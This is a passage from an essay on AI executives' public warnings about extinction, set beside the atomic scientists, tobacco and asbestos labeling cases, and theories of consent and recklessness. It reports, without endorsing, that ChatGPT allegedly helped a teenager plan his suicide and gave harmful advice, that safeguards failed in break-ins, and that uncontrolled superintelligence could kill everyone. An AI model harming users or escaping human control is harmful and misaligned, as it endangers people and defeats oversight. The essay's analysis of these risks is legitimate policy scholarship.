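| Szilard and Einstein, 1939 | A German atomic bomb; privately, to Roosevelt | No; they asked for faster work | Research funds for Szilard | A small committee, then a full program |
| Rotblat, 1944 | Officials forbade him to explain his reasons | Yes | Nothing | One physicist fewer |
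| Chicago scientists, 1945 | An arms race; secretly, to the government | No | Support for later research | Nothing before Hiroshima |
| Oppenheimer's committee, 1949 | The hydrogen bomb; secretly, to the government | It advised against starting | Little | Truman overruled it |
| Berg's group, 1974 | Dangerous microbes; publicly | Yes, until they had rules | Self-regulation; a patent for two members' universities | Binding conditions on NIH funding |
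| Influenza researchers, 2012 | They answered others' fears; publicly | Yes, after the disputed experiments | Control of their field | A year's delay |
| Mirror-life authors, 2024 | Mirror bacteria; publicly | Yes, those who had worked toward them | No product to sell | Too early to tell |
| AI executives, 2014 to 2026 | Extinction or loss of control; publicly | Only some work, for limited periods | Investment, shares and influence over laws | Some disclosure laws; no joint slowdown |

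AI executives have done better than the atomic scientists in one respect, by warning the public. But the Espionage Act barred Franck and his colleagues from doing so, and Altman faces no such restriction. The Chicago scientists gave their reasoning, a forecast and a remedy in a 16-page report that few people were allowed to read. The 2023 statement was public but only 22 words long. Amodei's 2026 essays are much closer to the Chicago scientists' standard.

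AI executives differ from the atomic scientists most in how much power they have. Szilard and Rotblat could not have ended the Manhattan Project, and Oppenheimer could only advise Truman. Amodei and his co-founders control most of Anthropic's votes and can stop its training. Coxon and Hubinger are closer to the Chicago scientists than their chief executives are. On this point, Calo is too kind to the executives in comparing them with Oppenheimer, who had no financial stake in the bomb and no final say over it.

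According to Popular Science, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff said in 2023 that the signatories were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'" and called this bluffing. That charge does not apply to Berg's group, whose members first postponed their own experiments. An executive could fairly reply that they gave up much less than he would. A laboratory could postpone one experiment and do another, whereas Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts to pay for.

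But stopping did not always mean giving up so much. When Musk and Altman first warned about AI, they could have campaigned against building what they feared, as the mirror-life authors later did. Instead, like Szilard, they set out to build it.

That choice also leaves them with Rotblat's problem of whether to continue when the original reason for the work weakens. The fear of a German bomb weakened in 1944, and if OpenAI and Anthropic are now as far ahead as some observers think, so has the fear that Google would win. The companies now point to other rivals, including China and each other, and some of these rivals are real, as the Soviet Union was.

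## How tobacco and asbestos companies used warnings as a defence

A company that warns people about its product can later argue that anyone who used it chose to take the risk. Suppose a smoker reads on the pack that cigarettes are dangerous, keeps smoking and gets lung cancer. The company can argue that she knew the danger, could have quit, and is responsible for her own illness. Lawyers call this defense assumption of risk. If warnings about AI worked the same way, executives would have a legal reason to give them, separate from any reason involving investors or rivals.

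### Cigarette labels and the Cipollone case

In 1964 advisers to the US Surgeon General reported that smoking was a serious health hazard. The Federal Trade Commission then wrote a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to state that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Congress acted before the rule took effect, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992). A 1965 law required a milder label on packs, "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health", and stopped regulators from requiring health warnings in advertisements.

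By 1969, when the limits on regulating advertisements were about to expire, federal regulators were considering a ban on broadcast commercials, and California's senate had voted to ban all cigarette advertising. Congress passed a second law that banned the commercials and strengthened the label to say that smoking "is dangerous". But the law also protected the companies by barring states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes.

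Tobacco companies disputed the danger in public but relied on the warning labels in court. In a 1954 newspaper advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", they wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". As late as 1994, the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, more than twenty years before the first warning label. She and her husband sued three cigarette makers in 1983, and she died of lung cancer the next year. The jury found that one of the companies, Liggett, had failed to warn her before 1966 and had broken promises it made in its advertisements. It also found that she had "voluntarily and unreasonably" encountered a known danger, and assigned her 80% of the responsibility. Her estate therefore received nothing, though the jury awarded her husband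 $400,000 for his own losses.

The companies also argued that the label laws overrode state law, so nobody could sue them over what they had said or left out since the labels began. The justices partly agreed, holding that the 1965 law blocked no suits for damages but the 1969 law blocked some.

| Smoker's claim about conduct after the 1969 law | Could she still sue? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings | No | A state would be adding a requirement about advertising |
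| Cheerful advertisements canceled out the label | No | Banning them would amount to requiring a warning |
| The company broke a promise in its advertisements | Yes | The company had imposed the promise on itself |
| The company lied about important facts | Yes | The duty not to deceive applies to every product |
| The company hid facts it had to disclose elsewhere, for instance to an agency | Yes | The duty did not concern advertising |
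| The companies conspired to mislead the public | Yes | The duty not to conspire to commit fraud applies to everyone |
| The company tested its cigarettes carelessly | Yes | Testing is not advertising |
| The company could have used a safer design | Generally yes | The companies conceded this |

Only four justices divided Cipollone's claims this way. Three others would have let all the claims proceed, and two would have blocked them all.

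The labels protected companies from claims that they should have said more, but people could still sue them for lying. Even that limited protection came from the wording of the 1969 law. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that requiring a warning does not by itself rule out other duties under state law. An AI company that warns people voluntarily gets no comparable protection unless lawmakers grant it, as they would if they required a warning and barred states from requiring anything more.

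### The claim that everyone already knew

Tobacco companies also argued that smokers had known about the danger long before the labels, and they hired historians to say so in court. Kyriakoudes (2006) analyzed this testimony in *Historians' testimony on “common knowledge” of the risks of tobacco use*. The historians testified that the public had frequently heard that cigarettes were deadly and addictive. They said they had done extensive independent research, but they also drew on shared material that the industry's lawyers had gathered for its lawsuits.

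Kyriakoudes's strongest objection is that they ignored the companies' own records, so they could not judge what the companies had done to influence public opinion. In the resulting history, he writes, "the tobacco industry all but ceases to exist". A historian who counts newspaper stories about cancer, but not the industry's efforts to rebut them, will overestimate how much smokers understood.

Tobacco companies also paid medical historians to testify that doctors had long had "honest doubts" about the evidence. *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (Proctor, 2006) describes how the industry argued that smokers were to blame because they knew the danger, while the companies were not because the science was unsettled. Both claims can be true only if smokers were right to be convinced by evidence that left experts unsure.

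Both critics testified for people suing the companies, so neither is neutral. Proctor wrote on the History News Network that by February 2004 they were the only two historians who had testified for plaintiffs, while about 30 had testified for the defense. But Kyriakoudes's main criticism does not depend on trusting him, because anyone can check whether a witness looked at the industry's records.

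Some courts have accepted the argument that the risks were common knowledge. South Korea's Supreme Court held that cigarette makers had warned people adequately, because years of news reports had made the risks widely known. *Epidemiological evidence in law* responds that many people start smoking as children, when they may not understand the danger, and are addicted by the time they do.

An AI company could make a similar argument with stronger evidence. Coxon's post reached a huge audience, and polls already show that most Americans are worried. A historian testifying in 2046 could easily find many headlines about the danger, but they would show only that people had heard about it, not that they had consented to the risk.

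### Asbestos labels that came too late

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of the day he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and the other workers thought it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, and the next year they found mesothelioma, a cancer. He sued the manufacturers and died before the trial.

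In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the jury's verdict for Borel's widow. Doctors had recognized asbestosis as a hazard by the mid-1930s, but three of the six asbestos companies still in the case had never warned anyone. Johns-Manville put a label on its packages in 1964, and Fibreboard and Ruberoid followed in 1966. The label stated that inhaling asbestos "in excessive quantities over long periods of time may be harmful". It advised workers to avoid breathing the dust and to wear respirators where ventilation was poor.

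The judges called the advice to avoid breathing the dust "black humor", because insulation workers had no way to avoid it. Borel had said that "you can't breathe" with the respirators. The words "may be harmful" did not convey that the dust could kill. The labels also came too late for Borel, whose illness was already irreversible.

The asbestos companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968, and also that the danger was obvious to the workers. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, which requires keeping up with research and testing the product. None of these companies had tested theirs. Under this standard, a company cannot excuse itself by claiming to know less than its customers, as the tobacco companies in effect did.

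The companies' assumption-of-risk defence also failed. They had to show that Borel understood how serious the danger was and that he voluntarily and unreasonably kept working despite it. His vague belief that the dust was bad for him was not enough.

The judges also relied on an earlier case about a polio vaccine that caused polio in about one person in a million. The manufacturer had argued that such a small risk was not worth mentioning. That court disagreed, because a patient has the right to decide whether to accept even a small chance of death or serious disability. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is at least 100,000 times as high. If an AI company sold a product with that chance of killing its user, the law would require the company to warn the user, and nobody would praise its candor. But Hubinger and the executives are mostly warning about models that nobody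 has built yet, so they are warning earlier than these rules would require.

### Why a safe design comes before a warning

The judges in the asbestos cases accepted that a product could be useful enough to sell despite a danger nobody could remove, as long as the manufacturer warned people. But under American law, a warning has become less likely to excuse a danger that the manufacturer could have removed.

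The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Its Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe when used as the warning directed was not defective. The 1998 products volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts is stricter. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. A warning does not replace a reasonably safe design, because users may not see the warning, pay attention to it or care enough to follow it. Courts need not follow a Restatement, but many have adopted versions of this rule.

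Safety engineers follow a similar order. If a metal press could crush a worker's hand, an engineer should first try to remove the hazard, for instance by having a machine feed the metal so nobody reaches in. If that is impossible, she should fit a guard that stops the press when a hand comes near. She should rely on a warning sign only for the danger that remains, because a sign works only if workers obey it every time, even when they are tired.

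Lawsuits over ChatGPT already treat design and warning separately. Adam Raine killed himself at 16 after long conversations with the chatbot. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), his parents accuse OpenAI of designing a defective product and, separately, of failing to warn people about it. A better warning might have answered the failure-to-warn claim, but not necessarily the design claim.

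For superintelligence, removing the hazard would mean finding a reliable way to keep the system under human control, or not building it. Guards include confining a model during tests and limiting who can use it. Warning the public that AI might kill everyone comes last. The warning is also weak, because ordinary people can do about as little to avoid the danger as Borel could to avoid the dust.

The companies have done some work on the earlier steps. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the July break-ins showed that their safeguards can fail, and Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

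A company might reply that it can't be at fault for rejecting a safer design if nobody has invented one. The Restatement partly supports this, because a person who sues over a design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. But it also allows courts to find a product defective without one if the product is very dangerous and nearly useless, such as an exploding trick cigar. Executives would answer that superintelligence could be enormously useful, but their defence would then rest on its benefits instead of their warnings.

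### How far the comparison holds

Tobacco companies printed warnings because the law required it and then disputed the science, whereas AI executives volunteer their warnings and say they believe them. The comparison is unfair to the executives in this respect. A closer match would be a cigarette maker that told smokers in 1954 that its product might kill them and kept selling it.

AI companies also publish cheerful advertisements. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Altman in June, describes some that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Cipollone's lawyers argued that cheerful cigarette advertisements had canceled out the label on the pack. They lost that argument because of the 1969 law, which covers only cigarettes. Even without that law, the argument would be hard to make about extinction, because OpenAI's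 advertisements promote today's models while the warnings are mostly about later ones, whereas cigarette advertisements and labels concerned the same product.

The comparison is weakest in who bears the risk. Smokers bought cigarettes, and many could have stopped, though addiction made it hard. Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill are bystanders, some of whom have never used a chatbot or heard of Amodei. To rely on assumption of risk, a company would have to show that these people understood the danger and freely chose to face it, and they had no such choice. The defense would work better against a customer who followed ChatGPT's medical advice after the company had clearly told him it was often wrong.

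Anthropic's prospectus is the closest thing in AI to a cigarette label, because the law requires its warnings and readers can decide not to buy shares. But those warnings protect Anthropic only against claims by shareholders.

### Warnings as evidence against the company

A public warning can also hurt the company that gives it. In many lawsuits the plaintiff has to prove that the company knew about a danger, and American courts generally let one side use the other side's own statements against it. To prove this knowledge, lawyers suing an AI company can quote its blog posts, while those who sued tobacco companies had to search internal records.

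Florida accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Attorney General James Uthmeier quotes Altman's 2015 post on superhuman machines to show that Altman recognized his project "could lead to an extinction level event". At a news conference, Uthmeier said that OpenAI and Altman had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company (Fortune, 2026).

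Two other suits cite Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and great companies. One, a complaint of nearly 160 pages that also deals with privacy, presents the remark as evidence that OpenAI disregarded the risks, according to Courthouse News. In the other, the plaintiff asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until OpenAI could show that it had adequate safety measures. He admits in his Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, that Altman was "probably joking".

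Lawyers have also used a statement that was not about extinction. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman replied that "we have a lot more to do". Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites the exchange to support its claim that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. The complaint concerns a man whose mental health got worse while he was using ChatGPT.

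Most of these quotations are weak evidence for what the plaintiffs need to show. Florida's case is about suicides, shootings and bad advice. Altman could have feared in 2015 that a superhuman machine would wipe people out without foreseeing that a chatbot would help a teenager plan his suicide. The Florida Attorney General also claims that the public can't avoid ChatGPT's harms because OpenAI makes no effort to tell people about them. That claim is consistent with quoting a public blog post only because the post was about a different danger. For the same reason, OpenAI could not use the post to show that it had warned parents about suicide.

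The warnings fit the November suit by four nonprofits much better, because those plaintiffs want to stop the development of the more advanced models that the executives were warning about. But these are all plaintiffs' allegations, and they do not show how much weight a judge would give the quotations. Companies can also try to benefit from past caution, as OpenAI did when it cited its training pause in response to Florida.

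Executives have a reason to keep quiet because their words could be quoted in court, but silence would protect them less than they might hope. Under the expert standard that the Fifth Circuit applied to asbestos, a company is responsible for dangers it should have known about, whatever its executives said in public. Silence would help more against a charge of recklessness, which requires proof that they knew of the danger and went ahead anyway.

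## Whether a public warning gives the public notice or consent

Notice is information about a risk that is specific and early enough for people to act on. Consent is a free and informed agreement to bear the risk, given by someone able to refuse. If a landlord tells a tenant that he will demolish her building next month, she has notice but hasn't consented. Cigarette makers treated notice as consent when they told juries that a smoker who knew the danger had accepted it.

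### Four conditions for notice

A warning gives people notice if it meets four conditions:

1. It reaches them.
2. It tells them what may happen and how likely it is.
3. It comes early enough.
4. It leaves them something they can do.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 reached governments. That September Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated its wording at the UN General Assembly, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) recount in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. The statement came early, more than three years before Coxon's post. But it didn't give the probability of extinction or propose a remedy, so readers could not tell how likely extinction was or which law to support. Governments could have devised their own remedies but mostly didn't. Druzin and colleagues point out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor President Biden's executive order of October 2023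 dealt with extinction, and the Trump administration revoked the order.

The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people. Axios reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views. Even if each view came from a different person, that is only about 1 in 70 people worldwide, though news coverage spread the story further. Hubinger's warning was also much more informative than the 2023 statement because he gave a figure and a period, but some listeners may have mistaken his rough guess for a measured failure rate.

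Whether this was early enough depends on whose deadline is right. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force three years and four months later, in August 2024. If work on a similar law began in September 2026 and took as long, it would use up most of the four years before Coxon's deadline but only about a third of Hubinger's decade.

The September warnings gave Americans fairly good notice and most other people much less. Many people feel powerless, including Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," in an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times carried. That was a little too pessimistic, because American voters went to the polls eight weeks after Coxon's post and could ask candidates to support Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. A reader in Nairobi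 had no vote in that election, and her own government has no authority over OpenAI's or Anthropic's training in the United States.

### Smith v Baker

A British case from 1891 shows why notice is not enough for consent. A worker named Smith was holding a drill while another crew used a steam crane to swing stones over his head. He knew this was dangerous and had complained about it but kept working, and a stone fell and hit him, according to the case summary *Smith v Baker & Sons*. His employers relied on the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that the law does no injustice to a person who willingly accepts a risk.

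The Court of Appeal sided with the employers. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the decision because it found no evidence that Smith had consented to the particular risk that injured him. As Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Smith v Charles Baker & Sons* explains, he could recover damages even though he knew of the danger and kept working.

Lord Justice Bowen had drawn the same distinction in an earlier case, which *Employer’s duty to his workman injured at work* summarizes. He pointed out that the Latin word in the maxim is *volenti*, "willing", not *scienti*, "knowing". He added that a worker may notice a danger without appreciating the risk, and that an employer does not meet his duty by "merely affecting the plaintiff with knowledge" of a danger.

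An AI company that warns the public puts people in Smith's position at best. They know about the danger, as he knew about the stones overhead, and many have complained. In some ways they are worse off, since Smith earned a wage for standing there and could have looked for another job. But the House of Lords treated consent as a question of fact, and a worker who understood the danger and bargained for extra pay to work under the crane might well have consented. A company claiming the public's consent would have to point to a similar act of agreement.

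### Hume's ship and Simmons's board meeting

The company might argue that people agreed by staying silent, which philosophers call tacit consent. John Locke thought that anyone who owned land in a country, or merely travelled on its roads, had tacitly consented to its government.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume disagreed. In *Of the Original Contract*, he asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is really free to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and "must leap into the ocean, and perish" to leave it. Staying on board doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority. Hume also thought that people could consent tacitly only if they believed the matter depended on their choice.

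People who want to avoid an AI catastrophe have even fewer options than Hume's peasant, who could in theory save up and emigrate. Nobody can move to a country that an uncontrolled superintelligence couldn't reach. Hume did allow one good example of tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its laws. An engineer who joins Anthropic after reading Hubinger's post is in much the same position, but she can't accept the risk for her neighbors.

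Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, developed Hume's objection by working out when silence does express consent. In his example, a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday, not Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks, so they have all agreed. Their silence counts as consent because they know he is asking for it, how to object, and when the chance to do so will end, and because objecting is easy and would do them little harm. If the chairman had told objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, their silence would not have been consent.

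Unlike Hume's passenger, most people can object to superintelligence without suffering for it. But nobody has asked the public for objections, or told them how to refuse, when the decision becomes final, or whether a refusal would change it. Their silence could therefore come from agreement, ignorance or despair. The political theorist Elke Schwarz made a similar complaint in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, saying that power was already too concentrated for people even to suggest collectively that companies not pursue such systems.

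Simmons also considered whether a government could make residence count as consent by formally offering every citizen the choice to stay or go, with help for those too poor to move. He doubted it, because people who left would still lose their homes, families and friends. An AI company can't make such an offer, because it would have to give every person a veto. Häggström accepts that this kind of veto would stop any project affecting many people.

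Some philosophers require less for consent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, explores treating tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. He was writing about states, but even this looser test would cause problems for the AI companies, because there has been a good deal of active dissent.

### The Superintelligence Statement

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon among the first to sign. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

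Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement made safety and public support separate conditions, so even if scientists solved the control problem, the signatories would still want the public to agree. But it doesn't define "strong public buy-in", which could mean a referendum, a majority in opinion polls or an act of Congress. It also doesn't specify which country's public has to agree.

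Public buy-in is also a weaker standard than consent, since a large majority can be in favor while a minority refuses. That makes it a more practical demand, because a society can find out whether most people support something.

### What people answer when pollsters ask

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette poll that the institute published with its statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults and had a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the other 95% could include people who were unsure or who would accept a race under some rules.

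Organizations with no stake in the statement have polled the public on the speed of AI development. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) report polls from before the September warnings, and three more polls came out during or after them.

| Dates | Sample | What pollsters asked | Answers | Source |
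|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly | Fox News |
| Feb. 17–23, 2026 | US adults | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| Sept. 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Whether to stop or slow AI, among other questions | Most wanted to slow it; very few wanted to stop it completely | CBS News |
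| Four days ending Sept. 20, 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Whether safe development or staying ahead of the world matters more | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead | The Straits Times |
| Published Oct. 8, 2026 | US adults | How fast AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |

Americans thought AI was moving too fast before Coxon resigned. The February and October polls had nearly the same results, but the pollsters offered different answer choices, so comparing the polls can't reveal a small change in opinion.

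Poll answers depend a good deal on wording. When Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between caution and keeping ahead, large majorities chose caution. CBS asked about competition separately, and most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Most also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. These answers don't support ending AI development altogether, but they are compatible with the institute's result, since a person can want better medical software now and still want superintelligence to wait.

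Simmons distinguishes consent, which is an act that gives someone else a right, from an attitude of approval. A person who answers a pollster is reporting an attitude, not authorizing anyone to act. So even if 90% of Americans had told Pew that AI was advancing at the right speed, they would not have consented to the risk. Polls are more useful for judging what a company might offer in place of consent.

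### Substitutes for consent

A company could argue that elected governments decide for the public, as they do when they license a chemical plant near a town where some residents object. Simmons doesn't count voting as consent, because the average voter has no intention of consenting to anything. Still, a legislature that debated superintelligence openly and then licensed it would give a company much more authority than it has now. Voters can usually replace a government that made a bad decision and reverse what it did, but they couldn't do that after human extinction.

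Polls also make it hard to treat Washington's inaction as the public's choice. In a survey of 1,330 citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of the technology. The Los Angeles Times reported that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

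Congress has even less claim to speak for people in other countries. Hume mocked the idea that the English had consented to their new king in 1688, when a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. If the 535 members of Congress decided for the whole world, each would represent about 15 million people, a thousand times as many as each of Hume's seven hundred. Druzin and colleagues argue that every state already has a duty under international law, based on the right to life, to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even while scientists disagree about how large that risk is. If so, people abroad could demand that their own governments act. But the authors concede that no legal framework for this exists yet, and Druzin himself signed the 2023 statement.

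Children can't vote, though parents and governments routinely make decisions for them. A parent may agree to a dangerous operation if the child would probably die without it, but not because the hospital has offered the family money. A government that accepted a risk on children's behalf would likewise have to show that the children stood to gain. As for people who aren't born yet, Hume said "republican writers will never allow" that a father's consent can bind his children.

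A second substitute is hypothetical consent, the claim that people would agree if someone asked them and they understood the benefits. It has the advantage of covering foreigners, children and future generations. When a judge appealed to the "virtual consent" of the whole kingdom, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham mocked him by asking whether he meant real or imaginary consent. Doctors rely on something like hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious patient, but only because they can't wait for her to wake up. An AI company can ask the public, and the polls suggest that most Americans would choose to go more slowly.

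Some people would also have more reason to agree than others. A man of 70 with cancer might accept a sizable risk of catastrophe to get a cure five years sooner, while the parents of a healthy baby might not. Future generations would have the least reason to accept extra danger for the sake of speed, because someone born in 2080 would benefit from a cure whether researchers found it in 2030 or 2050.

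The last substitute is use of the products. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool and 27% use AI every day. But use is a poor sign even of approval. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a bad effect on the country over the next decade, and 23% expected a good one. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which half of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, but 57% thought it was bad for society.

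According to a Pomona College lecture page, people who use Locke's roads don't mean to express anything by it, and they have no reasonable way to withhold consent. ChatGPT is easier to avoid than a road, but avoiding it doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe. Simmons accepts that taking a benefit can create a duty of fairness. For example, someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions. By the same reasoning, a ChatGPT subscriber may owe OpenAI her monthly fee, but it is hard to see how she could owe it permission to endanger her neighbor. The reasoning doesn't apply at all to people who have never used ChatGPT, such as a child in a village without internet access or anyone not yet born.

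### Why a warning may still be necessary

A defender of the executives can accept all of this and reply that a warning isn't supposed to be consent. It is valuable because people must know about a danger before they can agree to it, refuse it or vote on it. Simmons himself holds that consent must be given knowingly. Some of what people need to know, such as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, can come only from insiders. The Chicago physicists of 1945 had to keep their warning secret, so Americans could not debate whether to use the bomb until their government had already used it.

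Campaigners have used the companies' warnings to demand a public decision. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Superintelligence Statement, defended it as a request for adequate safety measures for a technology that, "according to its developers", has a significant chance of causing extinction. Without their statements, he would have had to rely on outsiders, whom the companies could have dismissed as uninformed. After Coxon and Hubinger spoke, Sanders arranged to brief other senators.

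This is a strong defense as long as the decision stays open. A surgeon who explains the risks of an operation has taken the first step toward consent, but the explanation is no use to the patient if she starts operating while he is still thinking. AI companies have mostly kept training more capable models while the public argues, which leaves people less time to decide. To make the warning useful, a company could name a step it won't take until legislators have voted on it, such as training a model that can do AI research without human help. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous releases would let elected officials refuse on the public's behalf. But it would apply only after a company had built the model, and it would give people outside the United States no say.

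## Whether warning lessens or increases responsibility for going ahead

An executive who warns the public but goes ahead without its consent may deserve some credit for speaking. Or he may deserve more blame than a silent rival, because his warning shows that he knew the danger. Comparing four hypothetical executives, each running a different AI company, can help separate the effects of knowing, warning and stopping. They do the same work, and each company's work adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

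- Una has no idea that her work is dangerous.
- Silas knows and keeps quiet.
- Wanda knows, warns the public and carries on.
- Stan knows, warns the public and stops.

Hubinger is roughly in Wanda's position and Coxon in Stan's, though neither ran a company. If nothing justifies the work, the pairs compare like this:

| Pair | Who is more to blame | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Una and Silas | Silas, unless Una avoided finding out | He went ahead knowing the danger |
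| Una and Wanda | Wanda, with the same exception | She knew too, and warning people doesn't change that |
| Una and Stan | Una, if she should have known; otherwise perhaps neither | He stopped when he understood the danger |
| Silas and Wanda | Silas | He took the same risk and also kept it from the public |
| Silas and Stan | Silas | He neither warned nor stopped |
| Wanda and Stan | Wanda | They gave the same warning, but only he stopped adding to the risk |

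### What Wanda's warning achieves

Silas lets his customers, his staff and legislators assume that his product is about as safe as other software. An engineer who joins his company may be doing work she would have refused if he had told her what he knew. Wanda's engineers at least know that their work may be dangerous.

Wanda's warning also lets other people protect themselves. For instance, an insurer can refuse to cover her company, and a government can send inspectors. Suppose her warning creates a one-in-ten chance of a law that would lower the total risk by ten points. On average, the warning removes one point of risk, half of the two points her work adds.

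But Stan's warning lowers the risk by the same point, and he no longer adds any risk. So these benefits make Wanda better than Silas but not as good as Stan. She might reply that people listen more to someone who still runs a leading company. That may be true of legislators, but Coxon reached his huge audience by quitting.

### Recklessness and negligence

The case for blaming Wanda more than Una is that Wanda can't plead ignorance. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a pattern for state criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. A person causes harm *purposely* if he is trying to cause it, and *knowingly* if he is practically certain that he will. He causes it *recklessly* if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and *negligently* if he should be aware of such a risk but isn't. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*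 explains that the four run from most to least culpable.

Una is at worst negligent, while Silas and Wanda may be reckless. Neither Silas nor Wanda causes a catastrophe knowingly, since someone who puts the chance at 10% or 25% isn't practically certain of it. The Code counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge only for an existing fact, such as whether a suitcase contains drugs.

In Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, recklessness requires that the defendant know of a substantial risk and that a reasonable person would not take it. Wanda's warning is good evidence that she knows of the risk, but it doesn't settle whether a reasonable person would take it. A surgeon may know that an operation could kill her patient and still be right to perform it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's reporter as saying that people serving a proper purpose may create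 "even substantial risks" without recklessness.

Wanda can't show that she heeded the risk just by pointing out that she talked about it constantly. A hunter who says "there may be someone behind that bush" and then fires has disregarded the risk. Precautions could help her defense by reducing the danger, but warnings alone reduce it only if somebody acts on them.

The Code would treat Silas and Wanda alike for going ahead. It generally punishes a failure to act only when the law requires the act, so Silas's silence would be a separate offense only if a law required him to speak.

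Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, makes the same distinction for AI. It would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026) reports that a developer would qualify only if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

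If courts read "recklessly" as the Code defines it, a negligent Una could keep this protection by publishing her reports, while Silas and Wanda could lose it. That would give companies a reason not to look too closely for dangers in their own models. The reporting requirement would reduce this problem only if it made companies run serious tests.

### Rosen and Zimmerman on knowing wrongdoing

Whether Una is to blame depends on why she doesn't know. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), the philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man who wanders onto private land. The man is to blame if he carelessly missed plain signs, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them, even though he could have checked the property records in advance. A frontier developer who didn't know the risks in 2026 would have had to miss many warnings.

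Rosen and Michael Zimmerman built a much more general argument from cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets it out. Applied to Una, it has four steps:

1. Una is to blame for harm she causes out of ignorance only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
2. She is to blame for being ignorant only if an earlier act of hers caused it, such as throwing away a safety report unread, and she is to blame for that act.
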